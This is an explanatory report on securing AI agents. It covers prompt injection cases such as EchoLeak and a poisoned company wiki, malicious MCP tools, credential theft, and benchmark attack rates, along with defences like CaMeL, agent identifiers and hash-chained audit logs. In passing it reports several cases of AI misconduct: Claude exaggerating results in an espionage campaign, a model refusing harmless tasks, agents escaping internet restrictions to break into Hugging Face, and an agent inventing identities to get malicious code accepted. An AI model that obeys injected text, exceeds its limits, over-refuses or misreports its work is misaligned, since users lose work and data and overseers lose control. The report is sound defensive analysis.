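*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent with no added defences. A filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 that used false data. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably also miss a forged invoice with a new account number.

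### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can write text that instructs the agent to send the private data to them.

The discussion paper *Securing Agentic AI* gives the example of a chatbot that answers staff questions from a company wiki. An attacker edits the laptop setup page to add hidden text telling the bot to email last month's payroll file to an outside address. An employee then asks how to check a payslip on a laptop. The bot retrieves the page, follows the hidden instruction and sends the file. No firewall stops the email, because the bot is using a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

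Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent this theft, but the invoice agent needs all of them to do its job. It reads confidential contracts and strangers' invoices, and it writes to suppliers. An attacker can also steal money through an agent that has no access to private data, as long as the agent reads untrusted text and can make payments.

An agent may leak data by a route that isn't obvious. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, which the employee did not have to open. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would include an image whose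 web address contained some of the confidential data. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send that data to the attacker.

The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links. It worked because Copilot put a stranger's email and a company's secrets into the same prompt, and because displaying Copilot's answer could trigger a request to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

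### The confused deputy

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it.

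An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool has little access, but the attacker can use it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off any alerts. The agent is a confused deputy, like the update agent that deleted the firewall logs, except that an outsider is misusing it.

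The company's logs look legitimate because every entry is true. The purchasing agent approved the payment and had permission to do so. An investigator would have to check what the tool sent the agent just before the approval, but would have little reason to do so while the tool still seemed unimportant.

In this scenario, the damage depends on the agent's permissions, so a company that vets each tool only by what that tool can access will underestimate the risk. If the invoice agent used a currency converter, an attacker might find the converter easier to compromise than the bank connection and almost as useful.

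### Malicious tools

The six agencies also warn about "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with malicious tools connected through MCP. The tests ran real tools in a prepared workspace and then checked whether the harmful action had happened, for example whether a file had changed. The table shows how often some of the attacks succeeded.

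| What the attacker did | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Made a tool ask for information it did not need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Made a tool's reply pose as a message from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| Made a tool return a false error message with instructions | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Hid instructions in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Planted instructions in data that an honest tool retrieved | 20.0% | 30.0% |

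GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool that posed as the user, but it nearly always supplied unnecessary information when a tool asked for it. In the paper's example, that information was only the name of the model, so the 98.8% rate does not show that GPT-5 would disclose a password as readily. But agents routinely fill in forms, so the request gives them little reason for suspicion. A malicious currency converter could include a field for "contract reference" or "payment purpose", and the invoice agent might fill it in.

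Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were generally easier to attack because they were better at using tools and following instructions. The ten models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results fit this pattern less well.

### Stolen credentials

An agent proves its identity to other services with secret keys or tokens. Anyone who copies a key can use it without access to the agent or its model. The six agencies say theft is easier when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief using an agent's key also avoids the safeguards the developers built into the agent, and software that looks for unusual behaviour may not flag the misuse because it treats the agent's identity as normal.

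This kind of theft does happen. Liu and colleagues planted cloud credentials as bait, and some of the routers they tested used them.

The agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job is complete and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. If the invoice agent makes all its payments in 20 minutes each morning, a payment key that works only during those 20 minutes is useless for 98.6% of the day. A thief who steals the key to sell later would gain nothing, but a program that uses each key as soon as it steals it might still succeed. Short-lived credentials also don't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent uses its own valid key.

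A short-lived key also offers limited protection if a service keeps relying on an old decision to allow access. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later compromises the agent's scheduling component can use sensitive account functions because the agent never rechecks its permissions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

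### How often prompt injection succeeds

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that a main agent delegates work to specialised sub-agents. They tested each of five models on 949 tasks containing planted instructions. The results below are for agents with no protection beyond what the models had learned in training.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
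|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |

The weakest model was probably hard to hijack because it struggled to complete any task, including the attacker's. The two older but capable models could carry out the attacker's instructions and often did. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 seem to have learned to ignore them, although Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the features of a security test.

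These low rates do not mean that the newest models are safe from prompt injection. AgentDojo's attacks are public, so developers can train against them. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. Success rates also vary with the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports rates of 50.4% and 34.7% for two sets of attacks on the same undefended model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

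The success rate of a single attack can understate the risk, because an attacker may be able to try many times. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a more restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 is older than Fable 5, so these rates may no longer apply.

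If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the rate for Fable 5, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 46 attempts:

1 − 0.985⁴⁶ ≈ 0.50.

Real attempts are not independent. An invoice that failed once will usually fail again, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer attempts. Invoices cost almost nothing to send, so the manufacturer's best chance of stopping a persistent attacker may be to notice the failed attempts.

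### When the operator is the attacker

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to the report, the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

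The report says the agent looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check what it told them.

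Anthropic could investigate because every prompt and tool call passed through its service. A single request to test a login page might come from any security firm, but an account's full history can show many such requests aimed at the same foreign ministry. Anthropic says it detected the activity in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

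Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out the evidence they needed to check it. Kevin Beaumont and others objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic also did not publish the operators' prompts, name the victims or show how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It had to correct one claim about the agent's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

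Anthropic may have withheld some of this for good reasons, such as protecting victims or not giving imitators instructions. It also sells Claude for defensive security work, so reporting a highly capable attacker could partly serve its interests. The broad account is plausible, but outsiders have little way to verify how autonomous the agent was.

Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download. When someone runs one on their own hardware, the prompts and tool calls stay on that person's computers, so the developer has no record of them and cannot see an attack or stop it by closing an account. Investigators would have to rely on traces left on victims' systems, records from internet and hosting companies, or the attacker's computers if police can seize them.

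Honest users have good reasons to run models privately too. The manufacturer could keep its contracts from the router and the model provider by running the invoice agent's model in its own building. But if a dishonest manager used that agent to pay a company he owned, only the manufacturer's records would show it.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Removing access the agent never needed is the defence with the fewest drawbacks. If the purchasing agent in the confused-deputy scenario could not alter contracts, an attacker who hijacked it could not use it to alter them either. The restriction would not inconvenience the company unless it wanted the agent to edit contracts.

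The harder decisions concern permissions that the agent does use. The manufacturer could restrict payments to accounts already in the supplier register. An attacker would then have to get an account into the register before receiving money, but new suppliers would wait longer for payment. The manufacturer could also use separate agents to read invoices and make payments, with neither able to do both. The six agencies recommend separating roles in this way, with strict controls on what passes between them. They do not measure how many attacks this would prevent or how much work it would delay.

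### Detecting attacks

Another approach is to scan what the agent reads or does and block anything suspicious. Frequent false alarms can make the agent much less useful. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an older AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of normal tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector designed for MCP. Across their ten models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, while task completion under attack fell from 56.50% to 48.91%. The tradeoff was particularly poor for GPT-5, where attacks succeeded only about 4 percentage points less often but task completion fell by 14 points.

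Rules written for a particular workplace can do better. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a two-layer defence with seven custom rules stopped every attack in its tests, with little loss on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote the rules for the same risks they tested, such as access to cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings. The result is encouraging for a company that knows what it needs to protect, but it doesn't show how the rules would perform against an unanticipated attack.

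### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A stronger design limits what a model can do if it is fooled. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models.

For the invoice agent, the first model would see the finance manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no invoices. It would write a short program to open each new invoice, extract the supplier and amount, find the contract, and pay if they match. The second model would read the invoices and fill in the values, but have no tools. An ordinary program would run the steps, track where each value came from, and check it against the company's rules before each tool call.

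If an invoice then contained a sentence telling the agent to email all its contracts to a stranger, it would have no effect, because only the second model would read the sentence and the program has no step for sending contracts. The invoice could still supply a false account number. To prevent that, the company would need to require that account numbers come from the contract or the register.

The first version of the paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, a figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also cites. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for the same system without protection. By the revised figures, the protection prevents the agent from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do.

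The drawback is much greater for weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and several alternatives on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own computers. In three of the alternatives, the agent's model writes its own restrictions. Progent has it write a list of permissions, IPIGuard has it plan which tool calls depend on which, and DRIFT has it write an expected sequence of calls and a checklist of their contents.

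| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also more than half of the useful work. Small models often wrote programs that would not run, in up to 68% of cases for one model. But when Progent's model wrote a bad list of permissions, the agent kept working and let attacks through. Some attack rates were low because the agents did very little. With DRIFT, four models had no successful attacks, but each completed less than 10% of its tasks under attack.

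In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model does not write any restrictions. Before it reads any outside material, it must list every action that changes something, such as a payment. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount and other important details. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. This follows from the design, because Xu and colleagues counted only attacks that needed the agent to take an action the user had not asked for. An attacker could still influence the wording of an email or the agent's final answer.

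### Protection across several agents

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when agents delegate work. In their example, CaMeL protects a main agent and two sub-agents. A user asks the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent fetches the records from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction, and the other sends messages.

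The main agent never follows the planted instruction, but it pastes the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats everything in that request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' data to the attacker. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by copying text from an invoice into its request for a bank-detail check.

One proposed design sends instructions and data between agents separately and uses software to enforce the separation. In attack tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with the new design.

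On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

CaMeL therefore seems to sacrifice less of an agent's work as models improve, but its measured benefit also shrinks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in these tests without CaMeL, so a company that added it would lose some completed work for no measured gain. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks outside the benchmark. It is strong for an agent that can move money, because resisting past attacks does not guarantee that the model will resist the next one, and weaker for an agent that only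 summarises public web pages.

### Which tasks become harder

Secure designs also cost money. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences required extra computing. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents, costs an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an unprotected agent. The difference is negligible for a company making a £40,000 payment, but might matter over millions of small requests.

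Tasks are harder to secure when the next step depends on what the agent reads. The survey gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a software project's documentation. A design that prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions cannot do this, because the user wants the documentation to determine them. Such open-ended work is much of the appeal of autonomous agents.

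None of these designs protects against a dishonest operator. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it would carry out a manager's instruction to pay a company he owns.

Paying invoices is better suited to a secure design because the steps rarely change. But CapLite would pay only the recipients and amounts in the finance manager's request, so it would have to ask her about nearly every invoice. If the manufacturer also let it accept account numbers from the contract store, most routine payments could go through without her approval, but anyone able to edit those contracts could redirect the money.

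## Can it be shown which agent acted, and for whom?

When a bank receives an order to pay £40,000, it can check that the order came with valid credentials, but it often can't tell whether a person or a program sent it, which program, or whose instructions the program was following. Developers can supply this information by attaching an agent identifier to the agent's actions.

### What an identifier has to contain

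The simplest identifier that Chan and colleagues consider tells the recipient only that some AI agent was involved. This is enough for someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, but not for someone trying to recover a payment. That person needs an identifier that points to one particular agent and to a fuller description of it, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. Four items on the card matter most to an investigator:

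- **The running instance** is the copy of the agent that acted, with its tools, its permissions and whoever started it. The manufacturer might run several copies on the same morning, only one of which read a forged invoice.
- **The underlying system** is the model and software that all the copies share. If it has a known flaw, the investigator can look for other payments the flaw may have affected.
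- **The operator** runs the agent and can stop it.
- **The principal** can say whether it wanted the payment made.

If a software company ran the invoice agent as a service, that company would be the operator and the manufacturer would be the principal. A regulator investigating a scam might start with the operator. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator that matches the identifier on suspicious transactions to an agent card, then asks the operator to investigate or to shut the agent down.

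Not everyone needs to see the whole card. For a payment, the identifier might be visible to the bank, the payee or both. How it is attached depends on what the agent produces. A request to another program can include an identifier in its header, the lines of information that come before the content. A header is easy to fake, so the recipient also needs some proof that the identifier is genuine. An image needs a watermark, which a hostile user may be able to remove.

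### Shared accounts and chains of credentials

Many companies give their agents a service account, which is a login for software. Suppose the manufacturer has one called "payments", and the invoice agent, its sub-agent, an old payroll program and two employees all use it. After the Hartley error, the log shows that "payments" looked up a supplier and sent £40,000 four minutes later, but not which of the five users took each action.

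If the agent uses the finance manager's own login, the log is wrong as well as vague, because it records her as the person who made the payment. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny transactions they authorised. If the manager said that the agent had made a payment, the log could not show whether she was telling the truth.

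NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Combined with short-lived credentials that narrow at each step, this could work as follows for the Hartley payment:

1. At 9:00, the finance manager signs in and starts the day's payments. The company's identity server gives the agent a signed credential that names her as the principal and this copy of the agent as the one acting for her. The agent may read invoices and contracts, consult the supplier register and pay up to £50,000 per invoice. The credential expires at 9:20.
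2. The agent starts a sub-agent to check the bank details and asks the server for a second credential. This one names the manager, the agent and the sub-agent. It allows one lookup in the register and expires after two minutes.
3. The sub-agent presents its credential to the register, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission before it answers.
4. The agent presents the first credential to the bank, which makes the same checks and records the names with the payment.

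If *M*, *A* and *S* are the sets of actions open to the manager, the agent and the sub-agent, the server has to ensure that

*S* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *M*.

Each step can remove permissions but never add any. An attacker who hijacked the sub-agent could not use its credential to send money, because the bank would refuse the payment. With the shared account, the sub-agent could make any payment the agent could.

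| What the investigator asks | Shared service account | Chain of credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What sent the payment? | One of five users of "payments" | The copy of the invoice agent that started at 9:00 |
| On whose authority? | Unknown | The finance manager's |
| What looked up the supplier? | One of the same five users | A sub-agent that this copy started |
| What could each of them do at the time? | Everything the account allows | The agent could pay up to £50,000; the sub-agent could make one lookup |
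| Was this the right Hartley Services? | Unknown | Unknown |

With the chain, the investigator can find the sub-agent's lookup within minutes, but they still have to read the register's reply to find the mistake. More detailed credentials might have prevented the mistake. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for permission to do something specific. They are an extension of OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another. If every lookup credential had to name a company number, the agent would have had to find Hartley's number in the contract before asking for the check.

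Some of the technology for this already exists. OAuth is widely used, and the SPIFFE framework gives running programs their own cryptographic identities. Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing permissions down a chain and narrowing them on the way, is still in development. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that people and agents require more from identity systems than organisations have put in place.

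### Identifying an agent to another company

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for advice on a NIST project to demonstrate these methods. Their questions show how much is unsettled. They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should change with each task, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk in November, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the project was still at the planning stage. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was also still inviting comments that month. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

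The first stage of the project will cover agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the manufacturer identify the invoice agent in its own systems. But the agent is external to the bank and the supplier register, which may have no reason to trust the manufacturer's identity server.

An outside agent can identify itself by signing its web requests. Meunier and Major (2026) propose a standard for this in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). With each signed request, the agent includes a web address where its operator publishes the public key for checking the signature. The website can then recognise the agent next time, even if it connects from a different part of the internet.

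A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Their draft does not cover delegation. A bank could learn that a request came from a particular agent service, but it would have to ask that service which customer the agent was working for.

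The signature may also cover very little of the message. At minimum, it covers the name of the website but not the page the agent wants or the data it is sending. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can choose to sign more, including a digest of the data. The draft doesn't require a digest because most automated requests only fetch pages, but signing one is essential for a payment, because otherwise an intermediary could change the account number without invalidating the signature.

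A related draft submitted to the IETF describes a "Signature Agent Card", on which an operator publishes an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. It resembles the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, but a public card is poorly suited to recording a customer's instructions about a particular payment.

A signed payment mandate could carry those instructions. In the simplest version, the finance manager uses her own key to sign a statement such as "pay up to £40,000 to this company number by Friday". The agent attaches the statement to its payment order, and the bank checks the order against it. The agent never has the manager's key, so it cannot increase the amount or change the payee. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records of agents' purchases to distinguish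 what a person intended from what the agent did. A mandate would help make that distinction.

Mandates work best when the principal knows exactly what she wants to buy. For routine invoices, the manager would have to sign either a mandate for each payment, which brings back the problem of people approving things without looking, or a broad one such as "pay any invoice under £50,000 that matches a contract". Under the broad mandate, the bank could check the amount, but not whether the invoice matched a contract it had never seen.

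### When a valid identity misleads

A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so the chain would correctly name the finance manager even for a payment she never wanted. An investigator who took her name as proof that she intended the payment would blame the wrong person.

Someone who steals an agent's access token can also pass as the agent. NIST recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the program must prove with each request that it holds a secret key as well as the token. A thief who copied only the token from a log could not use it, but one who took over the agent's computer might get the key too, or might have the agent make the requests.

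Cancelling a stolen signing key may take time. Under Meunier and Major's draft, an operator can remove the key from its published list, but websites will keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the list. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

Agents are also least likely to carry identifiers when they have escaped their operator's control. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes how OpenAI agents being evaluated in July 2026 got around restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July. Requiring OpenAI's agents to sign their web requests might not have shortened the four-day gap, because agents using an unauthorised route to the internet may bypass the software that adds the signature. In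 a separate test by the AI Security Institute, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

Websites cannot assume that every visitor without an identifier is hiding something. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major point out that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a program. Signatures therefore help a site recognise agents whose operators choose to identify them. To keep other agents out, the site would have to refuse unsigned requests for some actions, which is practical only if enough legitimate visitors can sign.

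### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a research survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six explicitly imitated ordinary traffic from the Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. These figures come largely from developers' documentation, so some agents may disclose more than the index records. Others may have added signatures since the survey.

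According to traffic data published by Arkose Labs, a security vendor, 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose sells products to businesses worried about this problem, and it must have relied on something other than verified identity to judge nearly all of these sessions legitimate. If its figures are roughly right, a website that admitted only agents with verified identities would turn away almost every legitimate one.

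Companies also seem to identify agents poorly, though the evidence is weaker. Stojan describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which reports that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and is described in its own text as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

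A company can replace its own shared accounts without waiting for anyone else. Signed web requests are harder to introduce because few agents sign and few sites ask for signatures, so neither side gains much by starting.

### Tracking people through their agents

If someone uses an agent to shop, book medical appointments and write to a lawyer, a record of what the agent did also reveals private details of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through the companies that run them. Those companies, or governments with power over them, could use identifiers for surveillance. A permanent identifier would make this worse by letting different websites combine their records.

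One remedy is a pseudonymous credential, which lets a website recognise an agent without learning whose it is. The operator records which user the credential belongs to and reveals this only for a good reason. Chan and colleagues suggest that an investigator should have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. For most other purposes, such as measuring how often agents handle financial transactions, a regulator could use totals, or records without users' names.

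Operators who sign their agents' web requests can already limit what the signatures reveal. Meunier and Major advise them to give keys to a company or a role instead of an individual, and to avoid permanent identifiers that work across many sites. But their draft does not offer anonymous authentication, and it advises agents that do not want to identify themselves to use something else. Frequent changes of identifier can also let an agent escape a bad reputation, because the next website cannot connect the new identifier to the old one.

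Pseudonyms also protect users less when their behaviour is distinctive. The operator of a supplier register could probably guess that an agent belonged to the manufacturer from the list of companies it looked up. Even agents with no identifier may be traceable. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system for attributing web agents' activity by fingerprinting them. Refusing to adopt identifiers would therefore not guarantee privacy, and users have more control over a credential they choose to present than over a fingerprint a website takes without asking.

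### Excluding independent agents

Identifiers could also help large companies shut out small ones. Meunier and Major's draft lets anyone publish a key at a web address without approval from a central authority. But it does not define how a new agent earns trust, and a website could accept only a few well-known names. A person running their own agent at home would then be unable to use the site, even with a valid signature.

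Companies that sit between many websites and their visitors could make such choices on a large scale. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) by default in July 2025. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and both companies have a commercial interest in how websites tell automated visitors apart.

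Websites have reasons to block crawlers other than suppressing competition. According to the same paper, in mid-2025 Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. But an agent that opens one page for one user puts far less load on a site than a crawler. If sites block both, developers have an incentive to stop identifying their agents. The AI Agent Index mentions one product, BrowserUse, that is advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

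The best answer to both objections is to require identifiers only for risky actions. Chan and colleagues argue that the amount of information required should increase with the risk. They cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information about traders only when their transactions exceed a threshold. In the invoice example, a website that publishes exchange rates could serve any agent that does not overload it, and the supplier register could accept a pseudonym. The bank could require a verified principal before sending money to a new account.

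This would leave most of the web open to independent agents, and it wouldn't have to exclude them from payments. The bank already knows its customer, so it could accept an order from an unfamiliar agent if the customer had signed a mandate for that payment. It would still have to decide whether to let unfamiliar software interact with its customers' accounts, and it might well prefer agents from a few large developers.

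## What can activity logs prove, and what do they expose?

A chain of credentials can show the bank that the invoice agent sent £40,000 on the finance manager's authority, but not how the agent chose the wrong Hartley Services. To find that out, an investigator needs the activity log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls, authorisations and results.

### What a useful record contains

The table shows three entries from a log of the Hartley payment.

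| | Entry 1, 9:05 | Entry 2, 9:07 | Entry 3, 9:11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent | Sub-agent, started by the invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Input and source | Finance manager's instruction, 9:00 | Invoice agent's request: "Find the account for Hartley Services" | Sub-agent's answer: account ending 731 |
| Tool call | Open invoice email | Search the supplier register for "Hartley Services" | Pay £40,000 to account ending 731 |
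| Permission in force | Read invoices until 9:20 | One register lookup until 9:09 | Pay up to £50,000 per invoice until 9:20 |
| Policy check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed: amount under limit, account in register |
| Human approval | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Result | Invoice for £40,000 | Two companies, accounts ending 731 and 046 | Bank receipt |

Entries 2 and 3 show that the sub-agent passed on only one of the two accounts, and that no policy check compared that account with the contract. The approval row is marked "not required" because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the log failed to record the approval.

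In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a similar record with eight fields. It includes the versions of the agent's software and tools, and it separates the call the model proposed from the call that ran, since the software in between may have changed it. They leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some providers may forbid customers to store it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, by contrast, advise companies to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions. A company could follow both approaches by storing the reasoning separately from the record and deleting it sooner.

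Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated failure, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for the policy check on a destructive command. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one correct, while a search of the structured records returned just the correct one. They designed both the failure and the searches, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

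### How a hash chain reveals later changes

Someone who wanted to hide the Hartley error could edit the second entry so that the register appeared to have returned one company. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches an existing fingerprint.

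In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*)),

where *e*(*i*) is entry *i* and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the example system in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as the starting value. The table shows what happens after someone edits entry 2. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

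| Entry | Fingerprint stored at the time | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | 9b70 | e2d5 |
| 3 | 03af | 71c8 |

A checking program recomputes the fingerprints in order and reports the first mismatch, at entry 2. If the editor replaces 9b70 with e2d5, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because that entry's fingerprint depends on the one before. To hide the change, the editor has to replace every later fingerprint too.

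A computer can do this very quickly, so a hash chain alone offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets its operator store the latest fingerprint in a separate medium that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. If the manufacturer's auditor had received 03af on the day of the payment, the auditor could detect the tampering because the rebuilt log would end in 71c8 instead.

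Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone revealed the changes at all but the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them. The chain also missed every alternative history they wrote from some point onwards, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing these histories with fingerprints published elsewhere exposed all of them.

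The time between these outside copies determines how much of the recent log someone could rewrite unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, suggests making a copy after every privileged action in high-risk settings and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For the invoice agent, a copy after every payment would be sensible.

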